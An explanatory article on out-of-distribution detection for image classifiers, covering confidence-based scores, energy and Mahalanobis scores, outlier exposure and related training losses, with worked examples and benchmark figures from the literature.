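# Outlier exposure for out-of-distribution detection, and how detectors based on output confidence are evaded

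## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why is output confidence used for it?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes with no option for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten. Inputs that fit none of the classes occur in real use when someone points the camera at the wrong thing, a sensor fails, or a patient has a disease that appears in none of the training scans. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting these inputs so that the system can refuse them or hand them to a person.

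A common detector uses only the classifier's own output and rejects any input that the classifier labels with low confidence. Outlier exposure trains the network to make this check work better, but small deliberate changes to an image can still defeat the check.

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the data the classifier learned to label, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in which a distribution is OOD, relative to a reference distribution, if nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the reference has almost none. Photographs of cars are OOD by this definition relative to a dataset of labelled animals. Sources disagree about dogs of an unfamiliar breed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*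 (2026), an introduction to the subject, counts breeds missing from the training set as OOD because they look different. Zhang and colleagues count an image as ID as long as its true class is one the classifier learned, so a blurry photograph of a dog is ID if "dog" is one of the classes. Experimenters usually avoid the dispute by taking their OOD images from a dataset that shows none of the known classes and deleting any overlaps they find.

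Four image collections recur throughout this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in 100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10's.
- SVHN has photographs of house numbers, also 32 pixels square, in ten classes, one per digit.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

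For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and SVHN is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as also differing plainly in style or domain. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, and version 1.5 sorts the test sets there by how well existing detectors do on them, so "far" means little more than "easy to detect". Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measured distance using the features of CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space. On their scale SVHN is only at middle distance from CIFAR-10, so the near and far labels are approximate.

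### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A detector accepts an input if its score, here the confidence, exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects it as OOD.

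Suppose a ten-class network is given a photograph of a dog and outputs logits of 8 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 1 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and eight values of 2.7, which add up to 3,151, so the confidence is 2,981/3,151, or 95%. For an image of a house number, the network outputs 3 for one class, 2 for another and 1 for each of the rest. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and eight values of 2.7, which add up to 49.2, so the confidence is 41%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the dog and rejects the house number.

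Raising the top logit for the house number from 3 to 6 would be enough to bring its confidence to 93%, and the detector would then classify it as in-distribution.

### How researchers grade detectors

Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other, so papers usually report two summary numbers. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images as follows.

| Confidence | ID images | OOD images |
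|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 7 | 4 |
| Below 0.60 | 1 | 15 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Of the 400 possible pairs here, the ID image is in a higher band in 333, a lower band in 12, and the same band in 55. If the ID image scores higher in half of those 55, the AUROC is about 90%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and below 50% the detector ranks OOD inputs above ID ones more often than not.

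FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. This version treats ID inputs as the positives. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is the required 95%. It also accepts 5 of the 20 OOD images, so the FPR95 is 25%. An operator would probably set a threshold this way in practice, since ID data are available before deployment and future OOD inputs are not.

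But one can just as well call the OOD inputs the positives, as the things to be caught. Then the threshold has to reject 19 of the 20 OOD images, which puts it at 0.90, and the false positives are the ID images that it wrongly rejects along the way: 8 of 20, or 40%. The detector and the images are the same, and the FPR95 has gone from 25% to 40%. (AUROC does not change when the roles swap.)

This matters because Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use the second version in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced outlier exposure. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged, and they argue that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms is what has practical value. Most later papers report the share of OOD inputs accepted, as Liang, Li and Srikant had already done in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural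 Networks* (2017). Two surveys, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), also define FPR95 this way. Zhang and colleagues are among the exceptions, as they too treat OOD inputs as the positives, although their main results are AUROCs.

For plain confidence on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, report 51.0% for the same score on the same type of network. The two papers count different errors and use different test images, so these figures don't show that one network was better than the other.

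### The confidence baseline

The use of confidence as a detector goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers, without any provision for out-of-distribution inputs, and checked whether the maximum softmax probability distinguished those inputs from in-distribution ones.

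Output confidence mostly distinguished out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones. In separating a network's own test images from photographs of scenes, it gave an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 network and 91% for a CIFAR-100 network. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC against letters in assorted typefaces was 85%. Results on text were more mixed. With five of twenty newsgroup topics held out of training, the AUROC for recognising posts from those topics was 75%. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, which are close to newspaper prose in style, it was 61%, not far above chance.

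The usual training loss is smallest when the network puts all its probability on the correct class, so training pushes up the top logit wherever the features of a known class appear. An image without those features tends to produce logits that are closer together, and the resulting lower confidence can be used to detect it. *COSTARR* (2025) summarises a version of this idea as the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that scores based on logits or softmax reject unknown inputs when familiar features are missing, and fail when an input contains unexpected ones. If this is right, confidence measures the presence of familiar features and provides little information about unfamiliar ones.

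Low confidence on OOD inputs is only a tendency, because ordinary training constrains the output only on the training data and does not penalise confident answers elsewhere. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) distinguishes uncertainty where classes overlap in the training data from uncertainty about inputs far from all of that data. A softmax layer can learn to lower its confidence in the first case, as with a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. This does not carry over to the second case, where the layer on its own can fail to lower its confidence.

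Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their MNIST classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. They pointed to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that a small addition to one logit can change the output greatly. Confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher. So confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a probability of being right. A seemingly cautious threshold, such as 80%, would have been no use against that noise, so the threshold has to be set from the scores that the particular network gives to ID data.

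Even the ranking depends partly on the random seed used in training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained repeatedly with the ordinary loss, changing only the seed. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC of confidence was 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Against SVHN, supposedly the easier test, it was 88.2% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On some seeds, the network gave highly confident labels to house numbers that looked like nothing in CIFAR-10. An operator who tested one network would therefore have learned only a limited amount about how the next would perform.

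### Other scores

Several later scores try to get more out of a trained network without retraining it. Four of them come up repeatedly.

ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to the confidence score. It divides the logits by a "temperature", which can be as high as 1,000, before applying the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in whichever direction raises the confidence. The shift tends to help ID images more than OOD ones, which widens the gap. (An attacker makes the same kind of change, but only to the OOD images.)

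The energy score, from Liu and colleagues, is log Σₖ exp(zₖ) at the usual temperature of 1. This is the negative of the energy, so a high score means ID. In the worked example above, it is 8.1 for the dog and 3.9 for the house number. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change the confidence, but it raises the energy score by 5. The overall level of the logits can carry information that confidence misses. In one real pair of images, a CIFAR-10 picture and an SVHN digit had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The level can also mislead, because, as *TriScore* (2026) points out, some classes get systematically larger logits for reasons unrelated to the input.

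*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) introduces the generalised entropy (GEN) score, −Σₖ [pₖ(1 − pₖ)]^γ, summed over only the largest probabilities. Setting γ to 0.1 makes the score highly sensitive to small departures from complete certainty, and omitting the smallest probabilities removes their random variation from the sum. For ImageNet, the sum covers the top 100 of 1,000 classes. GEN's AUROC averaged 85.8% across four networks and four OOD test sets, compared with 81.2% for plain confidence.

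The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018), uses the features h(x) from a hidden layer of the network instead of the class probabilities. It measures their distance to the nearest class mean: maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ), where μₖ is the mean feature vector of class k in the training data and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes.

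Confidence, energy and GEN depend only on the network's outputs. Energy requires the raw logits, so it can't be used with a service that returns only probabilities. ODIN's score is also computed from the output, but finding the right pixel shift requires access to the network's gradients. The Mahalanobis score requires the hidden features and statistics from the training data. The AUROCs in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran all the methods except GEN under the same conditions.

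| Score | What it needs | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | Probabilities | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | Logits and input gradients | 82.9 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | Logits | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| GEN | Probabilities | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | Hidden features, training data | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |

Plain confidence does surprisingly well. It narrowly has the best near-OOD figure in both settings and clearly loses only on far-OOD inputs to ImageNet. ODIN does less well than suggested by its first results, in which it cut the share of OOD images accepted by a CIFAR-10 network from 34.7% to 4.3%. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the pixel shift separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset, which an operator cannot do without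 knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate validation images.

No detection score is best for every network and dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found this again across two families of network. They also found that simple probability scores do best at a related task, detecting the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. This partly explains why confidence is still used. It takes almost no extra computation, works with any softmax classifier, and flags both out-of-distribution inputs and misclassified ID inputs.

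All of these scores use the trained network as it is. Liang and colleagues considered the obvious alternative of adding OOD examples to the training set, but dismissed it as intractable because the possible kinds of foreign input are endless. Outlier exposure, introduced a year later, was based on the assumption that training on a large sample of them would be enough.

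## How does outlier exposure train a network to be uncertain?

Outlier exposure changes only the training loss, leaving the classifier's architecture and the confidence check as they were. At each step, the network processes labelled in-distribution images and auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled pictures of other things, collected in bulk. Training pushes the output towards the correct class on the labelled images and towards an even spread over all classes on the outliers. Ideally, the output will also be spread out for kinds of foreign input that were in neither set.

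Hendrycks and colleagues state the objective in a general form. Training minimises

E_in[ L(f(x), y) + λ · E_out[ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ] ]

Here f is the network, L is its original loss on a labelled example (x, y), and L_OE is the added loss on an outlier x′. E_in and E_out are averages over the labelled data and the auxiliary outliers, and λ is the weight of the added part. The form of L_OE depends on the detector. For a classifier with K classes and confidence as its detection score, it is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output:

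L_OE = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

In most of their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that had already been trained. They trained image classifiers for ten more passes over the training data with λ = 0.5, and text classifiers for two more with λ = 1.0. Liu and colleagues reused the image settings and report batch sizes of 128 labelled images and 256 outliers. With those batch sizes, ten passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images expose the network to about a million outliers.

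Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using separate validation outliers, and kept it small enough to have almost no effect on classification accuracy. They found that training from scratch with outliers can work better than fine-tuning. If some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution, but the uniform target worked well enough on their data. After training, the outliers are no longer needed, and the operator goes back to comparing the network's confidence with a threshold.

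### The loss on a single outlier

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The outlier loss is −(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. An even split would give the minimum loss, ln 10, or about 2.30. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities.

The effect on the logits is easier to see if the loss is rewritten as log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the average logit. Its derivative with respect to logit k is then

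pₖ − 1/K

That is 0.91 − 0.10 = +0.81 for the top class and 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it lowers the top logit and raises the other nine. If each step acted directly on the logits with a step size of 1, three steps would lower the confidence from 91% to 80%, then 65%, then 50%. Real training adjusts weights that all images share, so the change for any one outlier is slower and less direct.

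The ten derivatives add up to zero, so the loss, like confidence itself, depends only on the differences between logits.

A network can make its logits equal by producing very weak features. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used the same uniform-target loss under the name "Entropic Open-Set loss". They pointed out that a feature vector of zero gives equal logits, and so minimizes the loss, if the last layer has no constant terms. Their small network, which classified handwritten digits and had letters as its outliers, came close to this. On test images of unknown kinds, its feature vectors had an average length of 32 after ordinary training and 1.5 after training with the uniform target. For digits, the average fell only from 95 to 50.

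Zero features minimise the loss on outliers, but so can large features in directions that don't affect the last layer's output. Dhamija and colleagues worried that a small change to such features could make the output confident again. They proposed a second loss, Objectosphere, which also penalises long feature vectors on outliers and short ones on known classes.

### Where the idea came from

The uniform target predates outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues credit it to *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), whose "confidence loss" uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the output. This divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the constant log K (1.85 instead of 4.15 in the example above), so the two have the same gradient.

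The two methods differ in where the outliers come from. Lee and colleagues thought that sampling the whole range of out-of-distribution inputs was infeasible and that outliers close to the in-distribution data would be more useful. They produced these with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One term of the generator's loss favours images for which the classifier's output is close to uniform, and another favours images that the discriminator classifies as real. Together, these terms push the generator to produce images near the edge of the in-distribution data. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, so each improves the training signal for the other.

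Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generator with a large collection of real images, which was simpler and more effective in their comparison.

At about the same time, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used noise. They made half of their outliers by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels, and then blurred them and restored the contrast. Noise made up half of each batch. (They also proposed a version that searches near each noise image for the point of highest confidence, an early form of training on worst-case outliers.)

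Their loss on an outlier is the logarithm of its largest class probability. This loss is also smallest when the output is uniform, but its gradient is different. For the outlier with a confidence of 0.91, the derivative on the top logit is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09, compared with 0.81 for outlier exposure. At a confidence of 0.999, the derivatives are 0.001 and 0.899. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution therefore has its largest gradient on the most confident mistakes, where the gradient of the other loss is close to zero.

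### Confidence as a ratio of densities

A large collection of web images will include some that look much like the labelled data. For such an image, one part of the loss favours a confident answer and the other favours spreading probability evenly across the classes. The output that best balances the two can be calculated exactly.

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the probability densities of the in-distribution data and the auxiliary outliers at an input x, and let p(k|x) be the probability that an in-distribution input x belongs to class k. The contribution of x to the average loss is

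−Σₖ [ p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K ] · log fₖ(x)

The outputs fₖ(x) have to add up to one. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when each output is proportional to the weight in brackets. (At the minimum, the ratio of weight to output must be the same for every class, or shifting a little probability from one class to another would lower the loss.) Dividing by the total weight gives the best possible output:

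fₖ(x) = [ p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K ] / [ p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) ]

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove this result and put it in a more readable form. Let q(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]. This is the probability that x is in-distribution if outliers turn up λ times as often as in-distribution inputs. The confidence is then

1/K + q(x) · [ maxₖ p(k|x) − 1/K ]

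The table gives the confidence for ten classes and λ = 0.5. A "clear" image could belong to only one of the classes, while an "ambiguous" one is equally likely to belong to either of two.

| p_in(x) / p_out(x) | Clear image | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 11.8% | 10.8% |

For clear images, confidence depends only on the density ratio and rises with it. Changing λ changes the confidence values (at equal densities, λ = 1 would give 55% instead of 70%) but not the order of the images, so in theory a different threshold can compensate. The ratio is relative to the outliers used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that q(x) is therefore the best possible score only if the foreign inputs encountered in use come from the same distribution as those outliers.

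The table also shows that confidence still mixes uncertainty about an image's class with uncertainty about whether the image is in-distribution. An ambiguous image from deep inside the in-distribution data scores 49.8%, about the same as a clear image at a ratio of 0.4, where outliers are two and a half times as dense as in-distribution data.

According to the formula, outlier exposure adds the same amount to every class, so it should never change the predicted label of an in-distribution input. Real networks follow this only approximately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of the known classes from shifted distributions, and outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. A negligible effect on ordinary test images, which Hendrycks and colleagues checked for, therefore doesn't guarantee a negligible effect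 on unusual images of the same classes.

### Where there is no data

If both densities are zero at x, the formula becomes 0/0. The loss is the same whatever the network outputs there, so training doesn't directly constrain that output, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole region, from −50 to 50 on each axis, the network remained confident in large areas around the two classes where few outliers had landed. When they drew 100 outliers from a smaller square around the data, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only where the labelled points were, and its confidence was low even in the rest of the region, where there had been no outliers. A network can therefore extend low confidence beyond the outliers it was trained on, but the loss does not guarantee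 that it will.

Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing outliers from a distribution that covers every possible input, so that the ratio is defined everywhere. Uniform noise does this in theory, since any image could come up as a random draw of pixels, but the chance of drawing anything like a photograph is negligible. They trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise, and it did so perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other kinds of OOD image averaged 46%, slightly worse than chance.

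The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the optimum, so in practice "no density" means "no training examples nearby". Most possible images fit this description, including many slightly altered versions of the outliers, and an attacker can search among these.

MixOE, which *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as an extension of outlier exposure, trains on blends of in-distribution images and outliers to try to fill the gap between the two datasets. The targets are blended too, so with ten classes, an image that is 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target of 73% for "dog". This doesn't necessarily help. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, ran both methods on CIFAR-10. At the usual threshold, MixOE accepted 51% of near-OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 20% for ordinary outlier exposure.

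### Is uniform the right target?

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the uniform target fails even with unlimited data. A classifier identifies the issuing country from a photograph of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country, so the correct output for a photograph of the common side is an even split over the countries. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, the classifier is trained to output an even split for them too. Confidence then can't distinguish a poker chip from the common side of a coin, although the two are easy to tell apart by eye.

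This is an extreme case, but the problem is general. An even split can mean either that an input belongs to no known class or that it belongs to one and the image doesn't show which.

Wan and colleagues raise another objection, that the uniform target ignores how much an outlier resembles each class. A school bus is foreign to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. In their small experiment with these classes, outlier exposure left school buses closer to cats than to trucks in the network's predictions. They call this "over-softening", and argue that shrinking the differences between the logits too much reduces the separation between in-distribution inputs and outliers.

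Their alternative target is a softened copy of the network's own prediction. The softening uses a temperature T, as ODIN does, but the network learns T during training, within a range of 1 to 10. With T = 4.5, the outlier from the worked example would get a target of about 23% for its top class and 8.5% for each of the others. The derivative on the top logit would be 0.91 − 0.23 = 0.68 instead of 0.81.

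The new target is perhaps less different from the original than it sounds. For any T above 1, the only prediction that equals its own softened copy is the uniform one. The target flattens as the prediction does, so the prediction for a pure outlier still ends up uniform, but more gradually. The measured gains over outlier exposure are mostly modest. The share of OOD images accepted fell by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 9 points for far-OOD images but by less than one point for near-OOD images.

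### A separate class for outliers

Another way to use the same data is to give the classifier an extra output, the reject class, and train it to put all outliers there. The outlier loss becomes −log p_{K+1}(x′). Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the best value of the extra output is 1 − q(x). This value depends only on the density ratio, not on uncertainty about the class, so a reject class can separate the common sides of the coins from the poker chips.

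A plain two-way discriminator between in-distribution data and outliers has the same optimum. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it works better if it shares its features with the classifier. When they combined the outputs of a classifier and a discriminator on CIFAR-100, the pair accepted 33% of OOD images on average if they shared features, compared with 42% if they were separate networks. Outlier exposure also has this advantage because it uses one set of features for both purposes.

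Results differ on whether a reject class detects outliers better than a uniform target. Dhamija and colleagues argued that it should do worse, since the network must gather all unknown inputs into one region of its feature space, however different they are. But the reject class beat the uniform target when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues found the reject class less competitive. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the models on the same schedule, the difference nearly disappeared. Over five combinations of datasets, the average share of OOD images accepted was 61% for an ordinary classifier, 19.5% for outlier exposure with a uniform target, and between 19.3% and 19.6% for a reject class, depending on how they computed the score. The earlier differences may have come more from training details than from the form of the loss.

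*Outlier exposure*, though, can start from an existing classifier without adding an output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, added a sixth output for outliers and had to go back to a network pretrained on ImageNet, because a new class would have disrupted the features of the already fine-tuned classifier.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

The loss in outlier exposure does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues train that level directly. They keep the ordinary classification loss and add two penalties on the energy score, written S(x) here, which rises with that level:

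- For an in-distribution image, the penalty is max(0, 23 − S(x))².
- For an outlier, the penalty is max(0, S(x) − 5)².

The margins that worked best were 23 and 5 for CIFAR-10, and 27 and 5 for CIFAR-100. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign, so its margins are negative. Its main text also swaps the search ranges for the two margins, but the appendix assigns the values correctly. Each penalty is zero once the score is on the correct side of its margin. The combined weight of the penalties is 0.1.

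The CIFAR-10 picture from earlier has an energy score of 11.19, and the house number has a score of 7.11. If the house number were one of the training outliers, its penalty would be (7.11 − 5)², or about 4.5. The CIFAR-10 picture's penalty would be (23 − 11.19)², or about 139. At the start, then, training puts more pressure on raising the scores of in-distribution images than on lowering those of outliers.

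Liu and colleagues also tried a single penalty on the difference between the two scores. The difference could be stable even as the scores themselves drifted, and training was more stable with two fixed margins.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also derived the optimum for this loss. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the best energy score is 5 + 18·q(x), with q(x) computed as if in-distribution inputs and outliers were equally common. The score therefore runs from 5 for an input that is certainly an outlier to 23 for one that is certainly in-distribution, and it ranks inputs exactly as a reject class or a two-way discriminator would. The penalties depend only on the overall level of the logits, so the classification loss determines the class probabilities. A network trained this way could be 95% confident about an outlier and still give it a low energy score, so the detector has to use the energy score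 rather than the confidence.

Two comparisons leave open whether the energy-based loss is better than the outlier exposure loss. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network accepted 3.3% of OOD images after energy-based fine-tuning and 8.5% after outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a different set of outliers and got 18.6% for energy-based fine-tuning and 15.2% for outlier exposure. Their comparison was uneven because they fine-tuned the energy-based network for only ten epochs and trained the other with outliers for a hundred.

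Training can also work without fixed margins. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a later method, VOS, that passes the energy through a small learned function and trains the result to predict whether the input is in-distribution. VOS uses artificial feature vectors from the edges of each class as outliers, so it needs no auxiliary images.

### Detectors that score inputs in other ways

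Some classifiers have a separate output for confidence. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) adds a small branch to the network that produces a number c between 0 and 1. Training mixes the correct answer into the prediction in proportion to 1 − c. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and c is 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the classification loss falls from 1.61 to 0.51. A low c therefore reduces the classification loss on examples that the network would get wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain that the training loss must also include a penalty of −log c, because otherwise the branch could output zero every time and the adjusted prediction would always equal the correct answer.

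Without outlier exposure, this branch learns only from in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on outliers by adding 0.5 · log c to the loss, which pushes c towards zero for those inputs. The class probabilities don't have to become uniform, because the detector uses c instead.

A multilabel classifier, which can assign several labels to one image, also needs a different target. Its output probabilities do not have to add up to one, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained all of them to be low on outliers.

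The general objective also covers models that have no classes. A density model assigns a likelihood to each image, and one would expect foreign images to get a low one. PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, did the reverse when Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, and gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They fine-tuned it on pairs consisting of an in-distribution image and an outlier, with the loss

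max(0, number of pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

where nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is high for images that the model finds improbable. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's nll is higher than the other image's by at least one unit per pixel. If the in-distribution image scores 3 units per pixel and the outlier 2.5, the loss is 1.5 per pixel, and it stays above zero until the gap reaches 1 in the right direction. Without a margin, training could go on reducing the likelihood of outliers forever, since a negative log-likelihood has no upper limit.

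For language models, Hendrycks and colleagues again used the uniform target, applying it to every token, meaning each word or character the model predicts. On ordinary training text, the model learns to predict the next token. On outlier text, they add a loss term, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. The detection score is the model's average number of bits per token, and a high score indicates outlier text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction gives a score of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits per word, however predictable the text would otherwise have been.

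## How well does it detect unaltered inputs, and what does that depend on?

To test outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier normally and measured how well its confidence separated ID from OOD images before and after fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers. They did this for SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels) and Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene).

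The outliers for the first three classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, 32-pixel pictures scraped from the web. The other two needed larger images, so their outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Each classifier was tested on eight or nine kinds of OOD image, some photographic and some artificial. The table gives averages over these test sets and ten runs. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly rejected.

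| ID data | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The averages slightly overstate how well the method works on photographs, because three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 are artificial: Gaussian noise, pixels set at random to one of two values, and computer-drawn blobs. After outlier exposure, the false alarm rate was below 1% on all three. On the five photographic sets, the average rate still fell from 40.3% to 14.9%.

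OOD images that resembled the ID data were harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate from 43.5% to 28.0%. With the datasets swapped, the rate hardly changed (64.9% to 62.1%). The Places365 classifier did not improve on photographs of 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, where the rate went from 87.3% to 87.5%.

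For a network trained this way, the outlier loss itself worked better than confidence as a detection score (a high loss means ID). Training pushes all the class probabilities on an outlier towards equality, so the small probabilities also carry information, which confidence ignores. When Hendrycks and colleagues switched from confidence to the loss, FPR95 fell further, from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet and from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100.

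Outlier exposure also brought networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, where any answer on an OOD image counted as wrong, the typical gap for the CIFAR-10 network fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points.

### Text and density models

For text, the classifiers were small recurrent networks and the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. These experiments used a slightly more lenient measure, the false alarm rate when the detector catches 90% of OOD texts. Outlier exposure lowered this rate from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

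Results for language models were mixed. The same measure fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicted newspaper text word by word, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicted it letter by letter.

PixelCNN++, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 15.8% against SVHN, which means it assigned a higher likelihood to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 image in about 84% of pairs. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%, but the model was still not a usable detector, because catching 95% of the house numbers would mean rejecting 87% of the CIFAR-10 images. Over all eight test sets, the average AUROC rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

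### What the outliers have to be like

The easiest outliers to make are ID images with noise added. A network trained on these quickly memorised what the noise looked like and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before.

Generated images did a little better. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks using the public code of Lee and colleagues, whose generator makes images near the edge of the in-distribution data. They then fine-tuned the same networks with real outliers.

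| ID data | Measure | Ordinary training | With generated outliers | Then with real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
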